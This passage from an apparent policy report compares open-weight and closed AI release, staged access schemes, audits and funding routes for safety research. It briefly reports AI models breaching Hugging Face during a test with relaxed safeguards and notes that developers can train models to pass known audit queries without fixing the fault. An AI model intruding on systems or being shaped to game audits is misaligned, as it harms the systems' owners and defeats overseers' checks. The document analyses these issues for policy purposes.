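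The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. A restriction on open weights that lengthened this lag would therefore have a safety benefit even if closed developers spent none of their income on safety. But an American ban on publishing weights would not have delayed either of the Chinese models that AISI compared.

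### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. This is the right kind of test for a model that anyone can retrain.

OpenAI decided to publish because the altered model did not appear substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In the Transformer opinion piece, researchers call this baseline a moving target and object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

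Suppose testers score how dangerous models are from 0 to 100, and every developer considers an increase of 5 points minor. The most dangerous model available scores 20. One developer releases a model that scores 25, a competitor follows with 30, and after eight such releases the score is 60. No developer has broken its own rule, although all of them might have refused to go from 20 to 60 in one step. Including closed models in the baseline makes this escalation even easier, because an open developer can then justify a release by comparing it with a model that nobody has yet been able to download.

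OpenAI's reasoning is still sensible for a single decision, since attackers already had models much like gpt-oss. A developer could reduce the drift by comparing its model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, and asking how much danger all releases since then have added. The developer would then know when the total had become serious, but it could not stop its competitors.

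### The breach of Hugging Face

Withholding weights keeps outsiders from running a model without its safeguards. But when OpenAI's closed models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself had relaxed the safeguards for a test, and it had not intended the breach. A policy that covered only the publication of weights would not have addressed this danger or the intrusions by Anthropic's models.

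However, the breach doesn't show that open models are safer. It resulted from a developer's own testing, and a company that plans to publish its weights also has to test the model first, so Moonshot could have the same accident the week before a release. After an accident, a closed developer can shut down every copy under its control, but once the weights are published, anyone could run the model in an equally careless test.

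A fair comparison of open and closed models would need the number of serious incidents for each, adjusted for use and capability. The strongest models are closed, so they may cause the worst accidents even if closed release is the safer practice. Counts of known incidents could also mislead if those involving closed models are easier to trace. Suppose open and closed models each cause ten serious incidents in a year. Closed developers use their usage records to trace eight of theirs, but investigators can trace only two of the others to an open model. Closed models would then look four times as dangerous, even though both kinds caused the same number of incidents.

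Hugging Face used an open model in its defence, but the comparison also depends on how often attackers use the same models, which is hard to know because they rarely publish their methods.

### Who saves money and who pays for defence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Published weights spare researchers that cost. The saving is a form of safety investment, although it would not appear in anyone's safety budget, and it lets money from governments and charities fund more research.

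If attackers can download a capable model, hospitals and water companies have to fix their software sooner and watch their networks more closely. The publisher doesn't pay for this work, and in most cases neither do the researchers who benefit from the release.

In a hypothetical example, a new open model saves research groups $10 million a year but leads 20,000 organisations to spend an extra $3,000 a year each on security, or $60 million in total. On these figures alone, publishing the model costs more than it saves. If an equally capable open model would have appeared four months later anyway, the release adds only four months of security spending (about $20 million) and research savings (about $3.3 million), so the ratio of costs to savings stays the same. If the model were less dangerous and required only $200 a year of extra security per organisation, the annual cost would be $4 million,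 which is less than the research savings.

The example leaves out successful attacks and researchers' discoveries, either of which could matter more than the money. It also counts all the extra security as a cost of openness, although some of it would help against closed models too. Better network monitoring, for instance, might have helped Hugging Face whether the intruder was an open or a closed model. A four-month delay could also be worth more than $20 million to defenders if they used the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have found first.

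A restriction that increased closed developers' safety budgets could therefore still reduce total safety research, if outsiders lost more than the developers gained. A restriction could also be worthwhile without increasing those budgets, if it saved thousands of other organisations from having to spend more on security.

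## Staged access and audit rights as alternatives

A developer can give outsiders more access to a model without publishing its weights. Under staged access, it might start with a few testers, then offer the model to everyone through a hosted service, then give researchers deeper access, and perhaps finally publish the weights. It can reverse any of these steps except publishing the weights. Audit rights let an outside body inspect a developer even without its invitation. Neither policy stops anyone else from publishing weights, so if the two policies secured as much safety work as a restriction on open models, the restriction would be unnecessary.

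### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI tried staged publication in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

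Outside researchers studied the smaller versions of GPT-2 between release stages, and their findings affected the next decision. In a Cornell survey described in OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

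However, OpenAI controlled only its own release schedule. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A similar project at the frontier would now cost far more, but staged release still delays access only until somebody else publishes a comparable model.

Every stage of the GPT-2 release made weights public, so OpenAI could have stopped the process but not reversed it. When it began selling access to its models in 2020, it kept the weights to itself. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, named this approach and described it in general terms in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer lets people use a system without handing it over, and controls both what they do with it and whether they can alter or reverse-engineer it. The developer can also give different users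 different permissions.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. In April 2026 the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company didn't put the model on general sale because it expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without the same caution, and wanted the owners of important software to fix their flaws first.

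| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards |
| 9 June | Organisations already using Mythos Preview | An upgrade to Mythos 5 |
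| 21 August | Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product | Scans that run on Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass a check | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with safeguards relaxed to suit their work |

The June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By then the partners had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). The harder work for security teams was now confirming each flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it, so a head start of a few months helps less than it seems.

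Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of the October scheme. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals who show identification. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users, lets organisations test systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The original Glasswing members moved into this tier. As of early December, Anthropic aimed to answer Defense applicants within two days and Red Team applicants within two weeks, though high demand was delaying replies to Red Team applicants.

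In six months, access to Mythos-class models for security work expanded from about 50 selected organisations to anyone with a suitable job, a paid account and a valid passport. The weights stayed with Anthropic and its hosts throughout.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI had started its own scheme in February, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI preferred to verify many defenders rather than pick a few. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Mythos Preview, which was then available to roughly 40 organisations. The scheme later became part of Daybreak, a programme with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers attack techniques.

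OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing, and on 1 September said it was the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

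OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, on 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that customers on most paid plans were to follow within days, while free users and those on the cheapest plan did not get access. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI began with businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later.

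Anthropic at first kept its whole model from the public, including for uses in law or chemistry unrelated to hacking, while OpenAI sold its model widely within days and withheld one ability. OpenAI's approach brings in more money sooner, but it depends on safeguards that reliably separate that ability from the rest. Anthropic adopted much the same approach in June, when Fable 5 began sending risky cyber and biology questions to an older model.

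### What each depth of access can answer

Both schemes give outsiders a stronger tool for their own work, but studying the model itself takes other kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts these by how much of the system an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the company's records about how it built and used the model.

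| Depth of access | What the outsider can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send requests and study the answers | How often does the model on sale refuse to help an attacker? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further through the developer's service | Is a dangerous ability still there behind the refusals? |
| Internal activations | Record and disturb the model's computations as it works | Has the model registered a fact about the user that could be swaying its answers? |
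| Full weights on secure premises | Run any experiment on the developer's machines | What could thieves do with the model? |
| Company records | Read training data, code, internal test results and usage logs | Did the developer find a problem and release the model anyway? |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the third row with an audit of whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to please conservatives or liberals. With queries alone, the auditor might find no difference in a thousand conversations and still miss one that would appear in the next. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't encode the user's politics and so can't be acting on them. This is stronger evidence than many harmless examples, although the methods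 are still imperfect.

Developers can also game a test that relies on queries. If they know roughly what the auditor will ask, they can train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries and treats them as the minimum for any audit. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of a leak than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's view, since an auditor can begin with queries and ask for deeper access when a question requires it. It would be a mistake to stop at this minimum, as was common in early 2024. As far as outsiders knew, voluntary external audits of leading closed models then involved only queries and a little documentation.

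Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy of the weights. A developer can let auditors run experiments on its servers through a special interface, or give them a mock model to practise on and then run their finished tests on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal data, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let a dishonest auditor reconstruct part of the model. Auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to hire them.

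The last row of the table matters most for the income claim. Even in-depth experiments on a model can't show how much its developer spent on safety, so checking that requires the company's records.

### Deciding who gets access before the decision comes up

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of their access decisions case by case. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, had proposed that developers publish a procedure in advance, called a Responsible Access Policy. Under this policy, a developer would at a minimum test what a model can do with each kind of access, assess the risks posed by each category of user, and commit to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

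In a hypothetical example, a developer opens a model to 50 hospitals and power companies. Under its policy, it will admit 1,000 more organisations after 90 days without confirmed misuse, provided that its filters block 99 percent of attack requests in an outside test. If a customer uses the model in an attack, the developer will restrict access to the original 50 again within a day. Anyone can check whether the developer follows the policy, and a hospital outside the first group knows roughly how long it will wait.

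Anthropic's current scheme tells applicants in detail what evidence they need, down to the certificates that testers should hold, but the company hasn't tied wider releases to conditions that outsiders could check. When it announced the June expansion, it wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards "that we have yet to develop". A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. These may have been nearly ready when it wrote that, and the company called them deliberately conservative, but outsiders couldn't compare them with a published standard. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

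Daybreak's criteria are looser. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen the wider security field. It could use the last criterion to justify admitting or refusing almost anyone.

A company could write a Responsible Access Policy to serve its commercial interests. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) doubt that developers will manage access well by default, partly because doing so may conflict with their duties to shareholders. They want governments to consider regulation. The case for a published policy is strongest when a mistake can't be undone, as with the release of weights.

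### Publishing the weights later

A developer could sell a model as a closed service while it is new and publish the weights once newer models have overtaken it. xAI did something like this in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year.

A short delay is enough to protect most of the income. If use of a closed model halves every six weeks, as in the earlier example based on Vercel's data, only about 5 percent of its lifetime use remains after six months. The larger loss would be in sales of the developer's next model, which would compete with a free version of the last one. That loss may also be small, because customers could probably already download something about as good as a six-month-old closed model. Epoch AI put the lag between open and closed models at four to six months in early 2026, depending on how it counted.

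Delaying the release of the weights also lets the developer watch how people use the model and gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. A few months' delay helps much more against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, where defences take years to build. A developer should therefore repeat its tests just before releasing the weights, using the latest retraining methods, and be willing to keep the model closed however old it is.

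Late publication of weights helps researchers who want to repeat an experiment on a fixed version, but not those who want to study the newest dangers, because more advanced models exist by then. Many researchers could not run the model anyway. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 required at least $200,000 of processors. A student might get more from a free account on a closed service than from weights they can't afford to run. Solaiman, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, thinks the debate has focused too much on what developers release and too little on who can use it.

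### A sample audit

An audit's usefulness depends on its details. For example, a hypothetical developer, Halden, is based in a country that requires yearly audits of frontier developers. Halden has said publicly that it uses 8 percent of its research computing for safety.

A regulator picks the auditor from a list of licensed firms, and Halden pays into a fund that covers every developer's audits. Halden therefore can't punish the auditor by withholding the fee or hiring a more lenient firm the next year.

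Three inspectors spend six weeks in a secure room at Halden's offices. They retrain a copy of the newest model to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. They read the internal test results and usage logs, and interview staff without managers present. From the computing records, they find that Halden had labelled 8 percent of its research computing as safety work. They judge that 3 percentage points of this went to making the model more reliable for customers, which leaves 5 percent. They also find that misuse monitoring was off for nine days in March, and that nobody told the board.

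The full report goes to the regulator and to Halden's directors. The public gets a summary of the findings, the methods and the depth of access, which leaves out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. Casper and colleagues insist on publishing the methods and depth of access because "no serious problems found" means little unless readers know where the auditor could look.

Halden has 30 days to correct its public statement and to add a backup for the monitoring system. If it doesn't, the regulator can fine it and then suspend sales of the model until a second audit is satisfactory.

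If Halden chose the auditor, paid it directly and could veto the summary, the inspectors might still do honest work, but nobody else would have much reason to rely on the audit. The audit's consequences also depend on how Halden releases its models. If Halden had published the weights in January, the regulator could stop it from distributing more copies, and could perhaps stop domestic companies from hosting them, but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

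### Promises, the Accord and the law

Several measures announced or in force by December 2026 resemble parts of Halden's audit, but they differ greatly in legal force.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator has an advantage over a yearly auditor because it can see models before release and watch how the company uses them internally. Such access would have been useful before the July breach of Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. But both promises are voluntary. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by rewriting its own policy, and it could rewrite this commitment too.

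On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord covers more companies than the September promises, including Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights. Trump called it morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that refused to let its auditor see the usage logs would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

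A binding duty on American developers would have to come from legislation, and two states have taken up different parts of the problem. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of developers. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency from 2027 and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. This would help a regulator like Halden's compile its list of firms, but it wouldn't require developers to give those firms access, so it needs to be paired with a law like Illinois's.

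The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the European market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, and if those are not enough, or if there is a question of systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

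| Measure | Who can insist on an inspection | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody outside the company | Loss of reputation |
| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | Loss of reputation and political favour |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines, and possibly restrictions on the model |

The European Commission may inspect developers, but unlike Halden's audit, the Act doesn't bring an independent auditor into every developer's offices each year. The effect of the Commission's powers will depend largely on how often it uses them and how many people it has who can retrain a frontier model. The Act also applies to open-weight models that pose systemic risk, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end European access to a hosted model within hours, but if the weights have been published,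 it would mainly end official distribution.

### What they do for safety investment

Staged access is compatible with a developer's income and may even increase it. After Glasswing's free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Suppose checking one large program for flaws takes 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. The check would cost $750, a small expense for a bank, and the $100 million in credits would have paid for about 133,000 such checks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) concludes that selective access lets both companies earn money from frightening abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

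Staged access gives a developer most of the benefits of withholding its weights, and usually gives outsiders more than withholding does. But it doesn't protect the developer from competitors that release their models for free. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Once one of them publishes its weights, people Anthropic turned away can download a substitute, and paying members have less reason to stay. Supporters of restricting open weights can fairly object that staged access works only until competitors catch up. That objection supports a restriction as a way to give defenders more time, not as a way to protect developers' income.

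An audit provides a way to check whether income becomes safety work, which the income argument lacks. An auditor at OpenAI in 2023 would have found the shortfall in the Superalignment team's computing power within months. But an audit only compares a company's conduct with a standard. Halden got into trouble because it had claimed 8 percent. A developer that had promised nothing and spent nothing could pass the same inspection unless the law set a minimum. Audits also bring in no money. The developer pays the fees out of its income, and at a small company they might displace safety work.

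Audits could do more for lead time than for budgets. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had to pass an inspection before a release, none of them would lose ground to the others by waiting for it. This requirement resembles the common rule in Gan's model, under which a much smaller reduction in danger justified a month's delay. Restricting open weights doesn't change the race between those three companies. The comparison with Gan's model holds only if a failed audit stops a release, which the Accord doesn't provide for, and only for the developers that the audit covers.

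### Delay, favouritism and dependence

Staged access makes some people wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that paying ChatGPT customers were annoyed enough about Astra that Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" within hours. Waiting a few days for a new chatbot does little harm, but delays for safety researchers may matter much more. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, guesses that public models will trail developers' internal ones by three to six months, and argues that such a gap becomes more serious as progress speeds up. In its illustration for February 2029, the best internal AI makes software research 84 times faster, while the version available three months earlier makes it 9 times faster. The post takes these figures from a forecast of AI progress called the AI Futures model, and says the comparison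 probably exaggerates the gap because outsiders do other kinds of work. Still, if AI ends up doing most safety research, outsiders with older models could fall far behind the developers they are supposed to check.

Developers can shorten some of these waits without opening the model to everybody, for instance by approving defenders such as Hugging Face in advance. Anthropic now gives Red Team applicants access to the lower tier while it considers their applications. A wait can also be deliberate, since it lets defenders use the model before attackers can. That reason doesn't justify making an alignment researcher wait for a model that the developer's own staff have used for months.

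The concern about favouritism is harder to answer. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, and a security firm without access may be unable to match the products of one that has it. The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. A neutral official would probably have picked them too, because they run software on which much of the world relies, but the investors' competitors have to take that on trust. Published criteria and a right of appeal to somebody outside the company would help. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right home for this kind of work. Government involvement, as in the Specialized tier, doesn't remove the problem, since officials can have favourites too.

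Developers use the same discretion to decide who may study a model. Commenters on the forum post report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards for a test before release, while Apollo Research, a similar group, did not get Fable without its strict filters on AI research. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a researcher who has just published something embarrassing about a developer will still wonder whether the developer will approve their next application. One commenter defended evaluators who keep quiet about special access, arguing that disclosure would bring developers more requests and make them less generous, at least while outsiders rely "solely on their goodwill". Others in the discussion objected strongly, because an evaluator that keeps the terms of its access secret can't easily complain about the access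 it was denied.

Auditors who depend on a developer for access, fees and future work have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. American law requires auditors of public companies to register with an oversight board and restricts their conflicts of interest, and Casper and colleagues propose borrowing from these rules. Assigning auditors and pooling their fees, as in Halden's country, would remove the most obvious pressure, but auditors would still depend on developers for expertise. An inspector needs the developer's code, and often its engineers' help, to retrain a frontier model properly, and most of the people who could manage without that help already work for the developers.

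## Paying for safety work from other sources

An audit can reveal that a developer spends too little on safety, but somebody still has to pay for the missing work. According to the fifth step of the income claim, nobody except the closed developers could. There are at least four other ways to raise the money:

| Route | Who pays | Who decides how to spend it | What the amount depends on | Does it reach frontier models? |
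|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public budgets | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials | The next budget | Only with developers' cooperation |
| Philanthropy | Donors, many of them rich in AI shares | Donors | Share prices and donors' interests | Only with developers' cooperation |
| Required spending | Developers | Developers, within a legal definition | The size of their research budgets | Yes |
| Levies | Developers or their customers | The legislature | Sales, or purchases of computing power | Depends on who receives the money |

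### Public budgets

In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, its AI testing body, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models. The Treasury spread its new funding for research on AI and the economy over three years but did not say how long AISI's funding would last. The £120 million is about $161 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Even if AISI spent it all in one year, that would be about 1.3 percent of the $12 billion that CNA reports for Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025.

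AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers. In February 2026 the fund had £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the British technology ministry's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts a typical grant at between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing power and expert advice. The subjects include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. OpenAI said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, and that outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

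Closed developers pay for part of this fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers, along with Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

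The American research facility that NTIA discussed in 2024 was a larger proposal, at about $430 million a year. But it was meant for AI research in general, so safety researchers would have had to compete with other AI researchers for its computing power.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends even more on closed developers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* sets out £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models. The companies will also give the lab trusted access to models they may not offer to everyone. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines, so it mainly protects people from biological threats and does little to make the models safer.

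Credits cost a developer less than their face value. If each dollar of computing brings Anthropic about $6.80 in sales, as estimated earlier, £100 million of credits might use only £15 million of computing. But if paying customers were waiting for the same processors, Anthropic would give up closer to £100 million in sales. Credits are therefore cheap to provide for a developer with spare capacity, but not for one that is short of processors.

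### Philanthropy and AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists AI Resilience as one of three priority programmes on its website. This programme supports technical ways of reducing AI's risks. The Foundation also makes grants for other purposes. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism. These grants may do a lot of good, but they are not meant to make frontier models safer.

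The foundation could afford far more. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a Chinese financial post labelled as AI-generated, values the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares. It puts the foundation's grants at about $41 million in 2025 and its new commitments at $1 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The post is weak evidence, so the figures need confirmation. If they are roughly right, the foundation gave away very little of its wealth in 2025 but has committed much more since.

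Anthropic created something similar shortly before it listed its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a new Public Benefit Fund that receives 5 percent of the company's shares. The board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. Mint puts the first transfer at 846,840,960 shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price. Selling 1 percent of them would raise about $700 million, more than four times AISI's extra money.

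However, the fund doesn't seem mainly intended for safety research. Anthropic suggests donations to charities, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers who lose out to AI. It keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company, arguing that this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. That reasoning weakens the income argument, because work with commercial value needs less protection from a fall in income. It also doesn't cover research that would help the public but earn Anthropic nothing, which is where a charitable fund would be most useful.

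Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the fund's money is still the company's. According to thezvi, the fund's shares carry no votes until it sells them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline value or details of how it would govern the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some influence through the board, but the Associated Press reports that a committee the founders are expected to control must approve the seventh director. The trust therefore can't choose a majority of the board on its own.

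The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. These pledges, the fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations together earmark about 20 percent of Anthropic for public purposes. The founders' pledges are not binding, but they can donate without losing control of the company. Mint notes that each founder can sell or give away up to 98 percent of their shares and still keep a vote in the special share that controls it.

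### When the donor's shares fall

Both funds get their wealth from closed developers, so they may be poor insurance against a collapse in those developers' income. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion at baseline, making the fund's 5 percent worth $50 billion. If the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the extra 2 percent, the stake is worth $105 billion. If free models instead cut Anthropic's value in half, the stake falls to $25 billion, and the fund would have less to give just when the company was looking for savings.

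A fund can reduce this risk by selling shares early. If it sold $10 billion in shares and earned 4 percent a year above inflation on the proceeds, it could pay for $400 million of research every year, whatever happened to Anthropic afterwards. It would give up some of the gains if the shares kept rising, and selling quickly could push the price down. But a fund that exists to pay for safety should probably accept these drawbacks, since its grants would be most valuable when developers were cutting back.

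So closed developers' past success can pay for safety work even if they earn much less in future. This supports critics of the fifth step only if the owners of the shares sell them and spend the money on safety, and so far they have mostly announced other plans. Some donors don't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, and several of them back the Alignment Project, but the whole project is small compared with either fund.

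### Requiring a third of research budgets

A government could also require developers to spend more on safety themselves. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They were asking for voluntary action, but a law could use the same fraction.

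The sums would be large. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A third of that, which excludes salaries, is nearly $2 billion, or about 12 times AISI's extra money. The money would also go directly to people who work on frontier models.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Bengio and colleagues include honesty, robustness in unfamiliar situations, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse. Customers also want honest and robust models. A hypothetical developer with a $3 billion research budget calls $300 million of it safety work. To reach a third of the budget, it needs another $700 million. It could move that amount out of training more powerful models, or it could relabel $700 million of existing reliability work as safety work. Relabelling would cost almost nothing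 but wouldn't make anyone safer.

A narrower definition would prevent some relabelling but might exclude useful research. A rule could count only increases over an earlier year, but developers would have a reason to understate their safety spending in that year. Auditors could examine a sample of projects, as the inspectors did at Halden, the invented developer in the earlier example, but they would still have to judge research that advances both safety and capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can measure computing power and can often tell training from serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

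### Taking computing from customers or from research

A developer can meet a safety spending requirement without new income by taking computing power from other uses. Gan examines which uses it should come from. In his model, a developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers can lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed.

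If the extra computing comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the original dates and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research would free up when it finished. The choice depends largely on how much of that freed computing customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, delay loses a lot of value, and in Gan's baseline taking the computing from customers loses less.

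Capability research becomes the cheaper source when it takes more than about 64 percent of the computing. Gan concludes that it would be cheaper at one laboratory, where at least 73 percent of computing costs in the 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. But on the earlier breakdown of Anthropic's costs, removing free use of Claude could lower that figure to 66 percent, which still includes safety research and internal use. Capability research alone could therefore be above or below 64 percent.

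In Gan's main scenario, taking computing from customers and spending more of it on safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received on average during the period. These risks are assumptions rather than forecasts, and the model has only one laboratory and represents competition as a 12-month limit on delays. A real developer might lose customers to a rival not bound by the same rule, so the rule would need to cover all the leading developers.

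### The safety tax

A government can also influence safety by changing what computing costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between firms that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. They use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equally capable one that isn't. It is a cost that developers face, and no government collects it. Each firm produces

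performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α × performance^(−θ)

- P and S are the amounts of computing that the firm uses for performance and for safety.
- A and B measure how productive the firm is at each.
- α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing.
- θ measures the safety tax. If it is above zero, safety gets harder as performance improves.

"Safety" here means the odds that a firm doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75 percent chance that it doesn't. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of all firms' combined performance. If any firm causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

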